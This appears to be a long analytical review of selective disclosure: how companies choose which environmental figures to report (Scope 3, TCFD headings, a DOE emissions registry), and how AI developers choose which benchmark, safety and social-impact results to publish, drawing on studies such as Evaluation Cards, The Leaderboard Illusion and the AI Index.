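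Companies sometimes know which categories they are leaving out. Klaaßen and Stoll cite a finding that, as of 2017, only a quarter of the companies reporting Scope 3 emissions to CDP covered every category they considered relevant. Some of the rest may have lacked the data.

The pattern may be weakening. ACT (2025), a commercial report, counted more than 5,000 companies that disclosed emissions from purchased goods, the most for any category. About 4,800 disclosed emissions from business travel and 2,600 from commuting. S&P Global and ACT may have counted different companies, so the change could be smaller than it seems.

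Business travel doesn't fit well with the claim that companies report what outsiders watch, because campaigners seldom care much about a manufacturer's flights. Companies seem to report them because the figure is easy to produce and does them little harm. A persistent gap in reporting on larger categories of emissions would look the same whether or not anyone watched Scopes 1 and 2.

*Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* found a similar habit among companies with poor environmental records. It covers 929 American companies from 2003 to 2016 and sorts 176 pieces of environmental information by whether SASB considers the issue financially important in the company's industry. Poor performers devoted a smaller share of their disclosures to financially important issues and more to obscure issues and general commitments, such as having a board committee on sustainability.

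This is nearly the opposite of the suspicion about scrutiny. If investors watch the financially important issues, then poor performers disclosed relatively less on the measures investors watch and relatively more on the others. However, the study measures shares, so the share for important issues could fall if a company published the same important figures as before and added minor ones. The study also ranks companies by an environmental score from the same database as the disclosures, so a company that publishes little may look like a poor performer for that reason alone. The result held after allowing for each company's disclosures in the previous year, but the study includes no event that raised scrutiny of one issue but not the others.

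### A climate standard with four headings

In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published recommendations for explaining how climate change could affect a company's finances. Two of the four headings, "governance" and "risk management," mainly cover procedures, such as who on the board oversees climate risk. The other two, "strategy" and "metrics and targets," cover the risks themselves and include emissions figures and goals. A company can truthfully write that its board discusses climate risk twice a year without revealing how large the risk is.

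More than 2,000 companies and associations had endorsed the recommendations by the time Bingler, Kraus and Leippold summarised their study *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*. Anyone could check whether a company had endorsed them, but checking what it then disclosed meant reading long annual reports. The researchers trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to read the reports, using more than 17,000 sentences on climate risk that people had labelled and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. They then used it to find climate information in six years of reports from more than 800 supporters and sort it under the four headings.

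From the standard's launch in 2017 until 2020, the amount of climate information in the reports rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Reporting on strategy and metrics stayed particularly low in every sector except energy and utilities. Bingler and colleagues concluded that companies' support for the standard was "cheap talk" and that they cherry-picked the headings that required the least important information.

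They had records from before and after, but no comparison with companies that did not support the standard. Counting text is also a crude way to judge the disclosure of numbers, because an investor may learn more from one table of emissions than from ten pages on governance. Even if companies wrote more about governance, that did not necessarily cause them to write less about metrics.

Hejrani's *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework* uses the annual reports of American companies from 2011 to 2023 to compare how disclosure changed after 2017 among TCFD supporters and among other companies. Supporters disclosed significantly more than other companies on governance, risk management and strategy, but not on metrics. Bingler and colleagues consider strategy one of the essential headings, so this result weakens the charge of cherry-picking.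 Share prices also tended to rise when supporters disclosed more, which suggests that investors did not regard the new text as empty.

The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different companies. Hejrani describes Bingler and colleagues' sample as 301 companies, only 53 of them American, though these figures apparently come from another version of their study. The lack of change in metrics is also ambiguous. Hejrani suggests that earlier standards and government rules had already led American companies to publish emissions figures, so the TCFD had little to add. Neither study provides evidence that companies disclosed less about metrics than they otherwise would have, so neither supports displacement.

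Evidence from France gives some reason to think that companies leave things out because the standard is voluntary. A 2016 French law required large financial institutions to report on climate risk in detail. Bingler and colleagues found much more disclosure in France than elsewhere as of 2020, and more of it concerned strategy and metrics. Other differences between France and the rest could explain this, but it fits the idea that companies leave out the harder headings when they can.

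Direct pressure may work better than a general standard. *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) found less vague climate talk at companies whose investors had engaged with them specifically on climate. An earlier version (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) used 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 and found that voluntary frameworks still left room for such talk. These results cover climate, the subject investors were asking about, and do not show what happened to the companies' reporting on water or waste.

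### A registry that let companies choose

American electricity companies had even more freedom in the Department of Energy's voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions, which accepted reports on single projects. Congress ordered the registry in 1992 so that companies could show what they had achieved. *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2006) explains that the government made the rules flexible to attract as many participants as possible. Companies could even choose which gases to report.

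A company could also choose its baseline, which could be its emissions in any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years, or an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. Suppose a utility emitted 10 million tons in 1990 and emits 12 million now. If it replaced an old boiler and saved 300,000 tons, it could report that reduction and nothing else. If it argued that it would have emitted 13 million tons without its efforts, it could report a reduction of a million tons. Both statements might be accurate, even though its emissions had risen by 2 million tons.

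Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions utilities reported with their actual emissions, which was possible because utilities also had to file detailed fuel data with federal regulators. They found that participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, as Lyon and Maxwell describe. According to *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a University of Michigan news release about an earlier version of the study, the utilities filed 550 reports over eight years, and in 323 of those cases (59 percent) their emissions had gone up.

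Companies in the programme published the reductions they chose to report and omitted their total emissions. The evidence of selective disclosure is unusually strong because an independent record shows what they left out. The evidence of worse conduct is weaker because participants tended to be large companies facing growing demand, and a utility that sells more electricity will usually emit more. Kim and Lyon found that joining the programme had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, so it seems to have affected what companies could claim more than how cleanly they generated power.

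The study covers several years, but no event in that period raised outside attention to project reductions while attention to total emissions stayed the same. The utilities gained a place to publish good news, and their totals remained in the fuel filings. The role of campaigners is also uncertain. The 2007 release said participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups, but the 2011 article found that pressure from such groups made participation less likely. If the later result is right, scrutiny discouraged companies from using the registry for selective reports. This would agree with Marquis and colleagues, who found that closely watched companies were less selective.

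In 2006 the government tightened the rules by requiring companies that wanted to register reductions, a more official form of recognition, to report on the whole company. Companies that did not seek registration could still file simpler reports, although the University of Michigan's release gives the impression that the requirement applied to everyone. By June 2025 the Department of Energy had proposed to rescind the requirements for reporting, certification and independent verification. Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group.

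### Good news as a distraction

A company might also publicise good environmental news to draw attention away from the rest of its record. Hora and Subramanian (2019), in *Relationship between Positive Environmental Disclosures and Environmental Performance*, tested this with press announcements of environmental efforts that went beyond legal requirements. Companies that make such announcements may differ from others to begin with, so the researchers matched them with similar companies that had made none, taking earlier environmental performance into account. They then compared the two groups' weighted total releases of chemicals on the federal toxic register.

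If the announcements were mainly a distraction, the companies making them should not have improved more than the others. Hora and Subramanian found that this kind of greenwashing did not appear to be widespread. This and TerraChoice's finding that hidden trade-offs were common can both be true, because a label can leave out a product's drawbacks even if the manufacturer is reducing its pollution overall.

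The result is reassuring about how companies behave on average, though a few could still be using announcements to distract. It is weaker evidence about what companies choose to report, because the law requires them to disclose their toxic releases. A company could cut those releases, announce a recycling scheme and still leave its water use out of its annual report.

*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) comes closer to testing a rise in scrutiny. It uses 228,912 transcripts of American companies' conference calls with investors from 2002 to 2019, and scores the language near environmental keywords for signs that a speaker is being vague or evasive. Companies that released more toxic chemicals per dollar of sales scored higher. They were more evasive in the year of the pollution and the first half of the next, when outsiders still had little information about it, than later.

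After the government added chemicals to the toxic register between 2011 and 2019, companies that had to report releases of those chemicals used significantly more evasive language than others. This could be a form of displacement, in which a company that can no longer hide a number speaks less clearly instead. The link between pollution and evasive language was also stronger at companies with more institutional investors, which does not fit the idea that attention always makes companies more open.

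But evasive language does not show that a company left out a figure. A manager who talks vaguely about "our environmental journey" may be avoiding the chemicals the company has just had to report, which outsiders do watch. The study does not track whether companies stopped publishing other figures, such as water use or spills. Companies that release the newly reportable chemicals may also have differed from others in ways that affect how their managers talk.

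### Why few studies can show that scrutiny caused an omission

The best studies of reporting each meet some but not all of the requirements for a test of displacement. The table includes the source of the extra attention or publicity because a company that chooses to join a scheme may already have been planning to change its reports.

| Study | What outsiders could easily see | What they were less likely to see | Records from before and after? | Where the extra attention came from |
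|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaaßen and Stoll | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 | No, one year | No change studied |
| Bingler and colleagues | Support for the TCFD | Strategy and metrics | Yes, but no comparison group | Companies chose to support it |
| Hejrani | Support for the TCFD | Strategy and metrics | Yes | Companies chose to support it |
| Kim and Lyon | Chosen reductions | Total emissions | Several years, no rise in scrutiny | Companies chose to join |
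| Hora and Subramanian | Announced efforts | Toxic releases | Yes, for conduct | Companies made the announcements |
| *Strategic Environmental Deception* | Newly listed chemicals | Frankness on investor calls | Yes, for language | The government widened the list |

As far as anyone can tell, most of the omissions in these studies are long-standing. Technology companies may never have published emissions from the use of their products, and the registry never required utilities to report their totals. The strongest evidence that a company withheld something it knew is the mismatch between company reports and answers to CDP, but nothing in that evidence links the withholding to scrutiny of another measure.

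Events that draw attention to one environmental measure but not another are rare. Pressure on companies tends to rise on many environmental subjects at once, so there may be no unwatched measure left to compare. When a rule singles out one measure, it often applies to the largest or dirtiest companies, and smaller ones make a poor comparison group. Data on the unwatched measure are also hard to find. Yang and colleagues could study small power plants because federal data already covered them. Nobody has a similar independent record of the emissions from making every part that a computer company buys.

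Researchers could still use the programme that Yang and colleagues studied to test its effect on reporting, by collecting the voluntary reports of companies with large facilities from several years before and after it began. Suppose that 40 of 50 such companies published a figure for purchased goods before the programme and 30 did so afterwards, while the number in a similar group outside it fell from 35 to 33. If nothing else had affected the two groups differently, the programme would have led eight companies to drop the figure.

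The answers to CDP could help explain why those eight companies stopped publishing the figure. If they kept giving it to CDP, they still had it and chose not to show it to the public, as the attention argument predicts. If they stopped giving it to CDP too, they may have stopped measuring it, as the multitask argument predicts, or they may have decided to hide it from everyone.

Researchers can use satellites to check the emissions figures that outsiders watch, but only for some sources. *Emissions Dissonance* (2025) compares the emissions that companies report with estimates based on satellite images and finds the reports inaccurate enough to doubt that they could ever be a sufficient basis for policy. Satellites are much less useful for Scope 3 emissions, which come from thousands of suppliers and customers who also do business with other companies.

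## How accurately AI developers report the most-watched benchmarks

Benchmark scores are the closest thing AI developers have to a widely watched emissions figure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table of the model's scores beside those of rival models. High scores can win the company customers and help it hire engineers, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

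Outsiders can check many of these scores, because anyone who pays for access to a released model can give it the same questions and mark the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation does it with its own reasoning tests, and universities, government agencies and companies that publish rankings run tests too. A developer that invented a score for a model on sale would therefore run a real risk of being caught.

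Outsiders usually can't test an unreleased version, though, or see how many attempts the company made. A correct score can therefore still mislead, because the company may not have stated the test conditions or may have picked the best of several attempts. Suppose a company gives its model the same 100 problems five times, and the model solves 61, 58, 66, 60 and 55 of them. If the company publishes a score of 66 percent, the score is correct, but it comes from the best attempt, and the average was 60. If the company also doesn't mention that the model used an unusual amount of computing power, readers don't know the test conditions.

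### How many scores anyone has checked

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database of published scores. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It separates first-party reports, which a model's developer publishes, from third-party reports, which anyone else publishes.

| What Reuel and colleagues counted | Out of | Share |
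|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark that only one party had reported | 49,865 pairs | 98.2% |
| Pairs that several parties had reported, with scores more than 5% apart on at least one metric | About 900 pairs | 7.2% |
| Metric groups that several organisations had reported, with scores more than 5% apart | 181 groups | 51.9% (94 groups) |
| Basic test settings that developers stated | 180 pairs that both sides had reported | 0.0% |
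| Basic test settings that outsiders stated | The same 180 pairs | 16.6% |

The one party behind the 98.2 percent figure is often an outsider rather than the developer. Outsiders published 186 of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, 383 of 401 models had scores only from outsiders, 6 had scores only from their developers, and 12 had both. So two thirds of the 18 models with developer scores also had an outside score to check them against, though 18 is a small number.

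The shares of 7.2 and 51.9 percent are compatible because they have different denominators. A metric group contains the scores for one model under one scoring rule. Organisations that report the same model on the same benchmark may use different rules, and only 181 groups contained scores from several organisations. Disagreement was common in those groups, but they make up a tiny part of the database.

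For all 180 pairs, developers left out both basic settings, which are the temperature (how random a model's choice of words is) and the maximum length of the output. Outsiders also reported settings poorly. Of all the results that Reuel and colleagues examined, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting they considered necessary for a rerun. Every result on benchmarks that test agents (models that carry out a task in many steps) lacked a description of the test plan and its limits.

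Stating a temperature takes seconds and would rarely embarrass anyone, so the gap seems more likely to come from habit than from concealment. The database may also exaggerate the gap. A setting given in a footnote presumably counts as missing if nobody copies it into the database. The database also doesn't include every published test. For example, it lists OpenAI as the only source for GPT-5's FrontierMath score, although Epoch AI runs that benchmark itself and has tested similar models such as GPT-5 Pro.

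### Why a different score is not proof of dishonesty

Chance alone can produce large differences between scores on a short test. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 problems, two accurately reported runs would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 62 percent of the time. With 1,000 problems, that would happen about 2.5 percent of the time. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their 5 percent threshold does not account for this, so some of the 94 disagreements may be noise.

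Scores also depend on test conditions. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 percent. Gaps can be even larger between two outsiders with no stake in the result. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported 20.9 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent. Meta published neither score, and the two testers may have used different instructions or tested different models that share the name.

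A useful check on a developer's honesty would use the same model, questions and settings as the developer did, and would repeat the test enough times to rule out luck. If the developer doesn't publish its settings, an outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or ran a different test.

### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said every other model scored below 2 percent on FrontierMath, while OpenAI was getting over 25 percent internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use an unusually large amount of computing power on each problem.

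OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI tested the released model and published a score of about 10 percent. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives the publication date as 18 April 2025.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's score of 25 percent and Epoch's score of 10 percent. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The different sets are unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI's score represents 45 correct answers and Epoch's only 29, so if the larger set contains nearly all of the smaller one, the released model also solved fewer of the original problems.

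The model itself had also changed. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimised the released version to be cheaper and more useful in general. On a different benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the version it had tested in December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

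OpenAI's score was probably correct for the test it ran. Chen mentioned that the test used a lot of computing power, and the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure close to the one Epoch AI later found. But most people heard 25 percent, and no customer could buy a model that achieved it. OpenAI did not say which version of the model the public would get or how much computing power that version would use, and in December OpenAI may not have decided either.

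OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". A developer with the solutions could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would then overstate its ability at mathematics. Epoch AI's account does not suggest that OpenAI did so, but the 50 withheld solutions give outsiders a way to check.

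Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsors from the outset. It now publishes its instructions to models, the limits it sets and a dated log of changes. One change, made in November 2025, favoured developers by letting models process ten times as much text on each problem. Newer models had kept hitting the old limit, so earlier tests may have understated what they could do.

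Outsiders can also get the marking wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI and Epoch AI both scored o3 on the uncorrected problems, so neither score is exact.

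### Choosing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating strong opponents. By 2025 the site had become the best-known ranking of chatbots.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main ranking in the run-up to the launch of its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. The paper used records of two million contests, covering 243 models, and a sample that the researchers collected from the site between January and March 2025.

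Picking the highest-scoring of many versions raises the score even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters ten copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each copy's score is typically off by about 10 points because the number of votes is limited. The highest-scoring copy will score about 1,215 on average. Its score accurately reflects the votes it received but exaggerates how good the model is.

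The size of this effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These can't both be right, since testing more versions should raise the best score. The gain depends almost entirely on how much the versions differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies that versions typically differ by about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

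LMArena, which runs the ranking, made a similar objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. It estimated that the gain from 50 tests was about 11 points after 3,000 votes and shrank to zero as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, reaches much the same conclusion for identical submissions.

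In a real test, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small model on LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the gap is within ordinary noise. But a company could still gain four places by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

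LMArena's correction removes only the effect of luck. If a company enters 27 versions that really differ and picks the one that voters like best, fresh votes will confirm that voters like it. LMArena considers this good because the ranking helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will tune models to the ranking instead of improving them generally. In the clearest case, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to suit human preferences. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). In a later post, Willison called LMArena's reply to Singh and colleagues disappointing because it did not address the cherry-picking or the unpublished scores.

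Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores, but Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. This is the closest of the cases here to a false report of a watched score.

Neither side of the dispute is neutral. Most of the study's lead authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models to visitors less often than they expected. LMArena, which was defending its own product, pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions, subject to capacity. However, the study found no private tests by academic laboratories, and its authors suspected that some developers did not know they could run them.

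The ranking, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing remains "preliminary" until the model has received enough fresh votes after its release. A developer that wants a ranking shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules address lucky scores and switched versions, but developers may still test several versions and see the results privately, and Arena does not publish the scores of the versions they abandon. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

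### The best conditions, in a footnote

Developers now state more about their test conditions than OpenAI did in its o3 demonstration, but the headline numbers still tend to come from the best conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", and footnotes gave further conditions. OpenAI reported a score of 99.99 percent on ARC-AGI-3, one of the ARC Prize Foundation's tests. The foundation measured 99.9 percent when Astra had a particularly powerful set of tools, within a fraction of a point of OpenAI's figure, and 63 percent with the test's standard tools. Both of the foundation's results were far above those of any other public model, but the 63 percent result may be more useful to a customer with ordinary tools.

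Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. The listed rate at which Astra made things up fell from 4.2 to 2 percent and later returned to 4.2. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the score that OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic, fell from 87.8 to 78 percent and then rose to 83. The corrected benchmark has 41 unpublished problems at this level, so these percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, and the initial drop of about 10 points matches a difference of four problems.

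OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of performance. Some of the changes raised competitors' scores, with two Anthropic models gaining one to two points on a test of medical questions. This is consistent with honest corrections, though a company can also rerun tests until it likes the result. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are normal and that companies should say what they changed whenever they revise a score.

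OpenAI's test for made-up answers is internal, so outsiders can't rerun it. Anka Reuel, who also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, and a Stanford colleague, Mike Hardy, said that Astra's system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.) Such a score appears in the same table as the watched benchmarks and may seem more credible as a result, but it receives much less scrutiny.

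### One try or every try

Even if a company discloses its settings and runs a test only once, the score may leave out something users care about. Someone who wants a model to process invoices needs it to be right every time, but a benchmark usually measures how often it is right on a single try.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered between 96 and 98 percent of questions correctly. When a model had to get every variant right on each of four tries, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

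The drop would have been much larger if mistakes had been unrelated. A model that gave each answer correctly 97 percent of the time would then get all 16 answers (four tries at each of four variants) right only about 61 percent of the time. The result of 86 percent implies that mistakes cluster, so a model handles most kinds of question reliably and repeatedly gets a few kinds wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. A user who knew this could avoid relying on the model for such tasks, but a single-try average does not show it.

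The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these percentages don't describe easy questions in general. Google also tested its own models alongside its competitors' and has released only about a fifth of the questions. Still, it published a measure on which its own models look less reliable than their usual scores suggest. Its rivals' scores fell too, so this did Google little competitive harm, but it is some evidence that companies don't always choose flattering measures.

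### Selection inside a watched measure

In these cases, scrutiny seems to keep developers from inventing scores for the models they sell. It has had less effect on which correct scores they publish. A company can choose the settings that suit its model, test a version it won't release and keep the best of many runs.

Such choices persist because outsiders don't know what the company has, which is also the reason Dye gave for silence about other kinds of bad news. Someone who sees a single score can't tell whether it came from the only run or the best of 50, so the missing scores don't count against the company. Limiting attempts in advance removes this doubt. In its newer benchmark of open mathematical problems, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It lists solutions from its other attempts but does not count them towards the score.

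Developers are selecting within the watched measure, so this is closer to manipulation of that measure than to displacement onto another. If "score with the best tools" and "score with standard tools" are instead treated as two measures, the developer's choice between them is selective disclosure. Either way, nobody has the records needed to tell whether scrutiny made the selection worse, which are those of developers' unpublished runs from before these benchmarks became popular. Scrutiny does give developers a motive, since Meta would have had little reason to enter 27 versions in a ranking that nobody read.

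## Which safety and social-impact tests AI developers publish

A developer can report a model's mathematics score accurately and publish nothing about whether the model treats some groups worse than others, whether it would help someone plan a cyberattack, or how much electricity its training used. If developers report the measures outsiders watch and omit bad results on the rest, the omissions should appear in areas like these.

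### Two kinds of benchmark

The simplest comparison is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. It shows which of 18 benchmarks developers reported for seven well-known models.

Nine of the benchmarks measure capability. MMLU and GPQA test academic knowledge, AIME 2025 and FrontierMath test mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified tests software repair. The others are MMMU (questions about images), ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), τ²-bench (customer service tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects).

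The other nine concern "responsible AI", a loose term for safety, fairness, privacy and similar qualities. BBQ tests for social bias, SimpleQA tests factual accuracy, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Cybench tests hacking skill, and WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Toxic WildChat covers offensive conversations, and MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test whether a model can manipulate whoever it is talking to.

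| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Stanford HAI concludes that almost all frontier developers report capability benchmarks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek do, but Meta and Mistral reported only three of the nine, and xAI reported no capability, safety or social-impact benchmarks for Grok 4.1. Reporting nothing may deserve criticism, but it isn't selective disclosure.

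The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between capability and safety reporting. Its capability benchmarks are mostly ones the industry has settled on, so developers were likely to report them. Developers have not agreed on safety tests in the same way, and one that measured bias with its own questions would still have a blank beside BBQ. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run internal tests and have people attack their models to find weaknesses, but says they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

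The newer GPT-6 Astra doesn't close this gap, since its published rate of made-up answers came from OpenAI's barely documented internal test.

A lack of suitable tests doesn't explain every missing result. OpenAI didn't report MakeMePay for GPT-5.2, although the test is in its own public collection. Of the nine tests, it reported only StrongREJECT. It may have had an ordinary reason, such as having moved to a newer test.

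These benchmarks also get less attention from outsiders. According to Stanford HAI, the best-known public evaluators, including Epoch AI and Arena, mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling. One reason is that fairness depends on the setting, so a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. Whether a model refuses harmful requests is easier to test uniformly, and some outsiders do test it. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers tried to trick it. A developer would have an obvious reason to publish only the rating for ordinary use.

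The AI Index reported the same gap in 2024 and 2025. The gap appears persistent, since nothing in the three editions indicates that growing interest in capability scores led developers to drop safety benchmarks they used to report.

### Seven social-impact topics

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covered many more models over a longer period. Anka Reuel also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, but the two studies are separate. The 2025 team scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, the earliest from 2018, and 248 sources published after a release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

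The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on each topic. A source got 0 if it didn't mention the topic and 1 if it made a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to interpret the result. Scoring was looser for financial and environmental costs, where a developer could earn credit by describing its hardware or use of resources.

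Developers scored 0.77 on average and outside sources 2.64. This comparison is unfair to developers because their average includes a zero for every topic they skipped, while outside sources are scored only on the topics they tested. For example, a university team that studies privacy doesn't get a zero for not covering carbon emissions.

Counting topics that developers did not address as zeros accounts for about half of the difference between their scores and outsiders' scores. The 186 release reports each had seven topics to cover, or 1,302 in all, and did not address 873 of them (67 percent). Their average score was about 0.56, which is lower than 0.77 probably because the higher figure includes reports that developers published later. If two thirds of the scores are zero, the rest must average about 1.7. So when developers did address a topic, they gave less detail than outsiders, but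 the gap was about 0.9 points instead of 1.9.

| Topic | Release reports that say nothing | Companies' average score at release | Outsiders' results in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content (such as hate speech) | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
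| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows fit the claim that developers report what outsiders watch. Outsiders tested sensitive content far more than anything else, and developers covered it best. Nobody outside tested working conditions, and developers hardly mentioned them. The rows between fit the claim less well. Outsiders produced three times as many results on bias as on environmental cost, yet more release reports left out bias. This may only reflect the looser rules for environmental cost.

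Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers in September 2025 to learn the reasons. One said that companies focus on toxic output because they worry about their reputation and already treat such output as a corporate risk, which is less true of bias. Another said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the other topics.

Developers were most open about offensive output, the topic that could embarrass them most. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot and post the answer, so a developer that stays silent about it can't stop outsiders from finding the problem. When xAI's Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, screenshots spread within hours. Fear of exposure did not make every company open, though. xAI's release reports scored zero on all seven topics, including offensive output.

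### Why environmental reporting fell

Developers used to report more about the environmental impact of training. The table below combines the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues published, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

| Year of release | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
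| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Reuel and colleagues describe a significant drop in reporting after the third quarter of 2023. In the yearly figures, the largest drop came earlier, between 2022 and 2023, and a second came in 2025. Reporting on bias fell more slowly, and reporting on sensitive content fell least.

A change in who was releasing models may explain part of this. Universities averaged 1.50 on environmental cost and nonprofits 1.33, against 0.59 for companies, so the average would fall as companies released a larger share of the models, even if no developer changed how much it reported. But some developers did report less over time. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, then only vague remarks for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports also became less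 detailed.

One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". These are two people's views, and they may have been describing the industry rather than their own employers.

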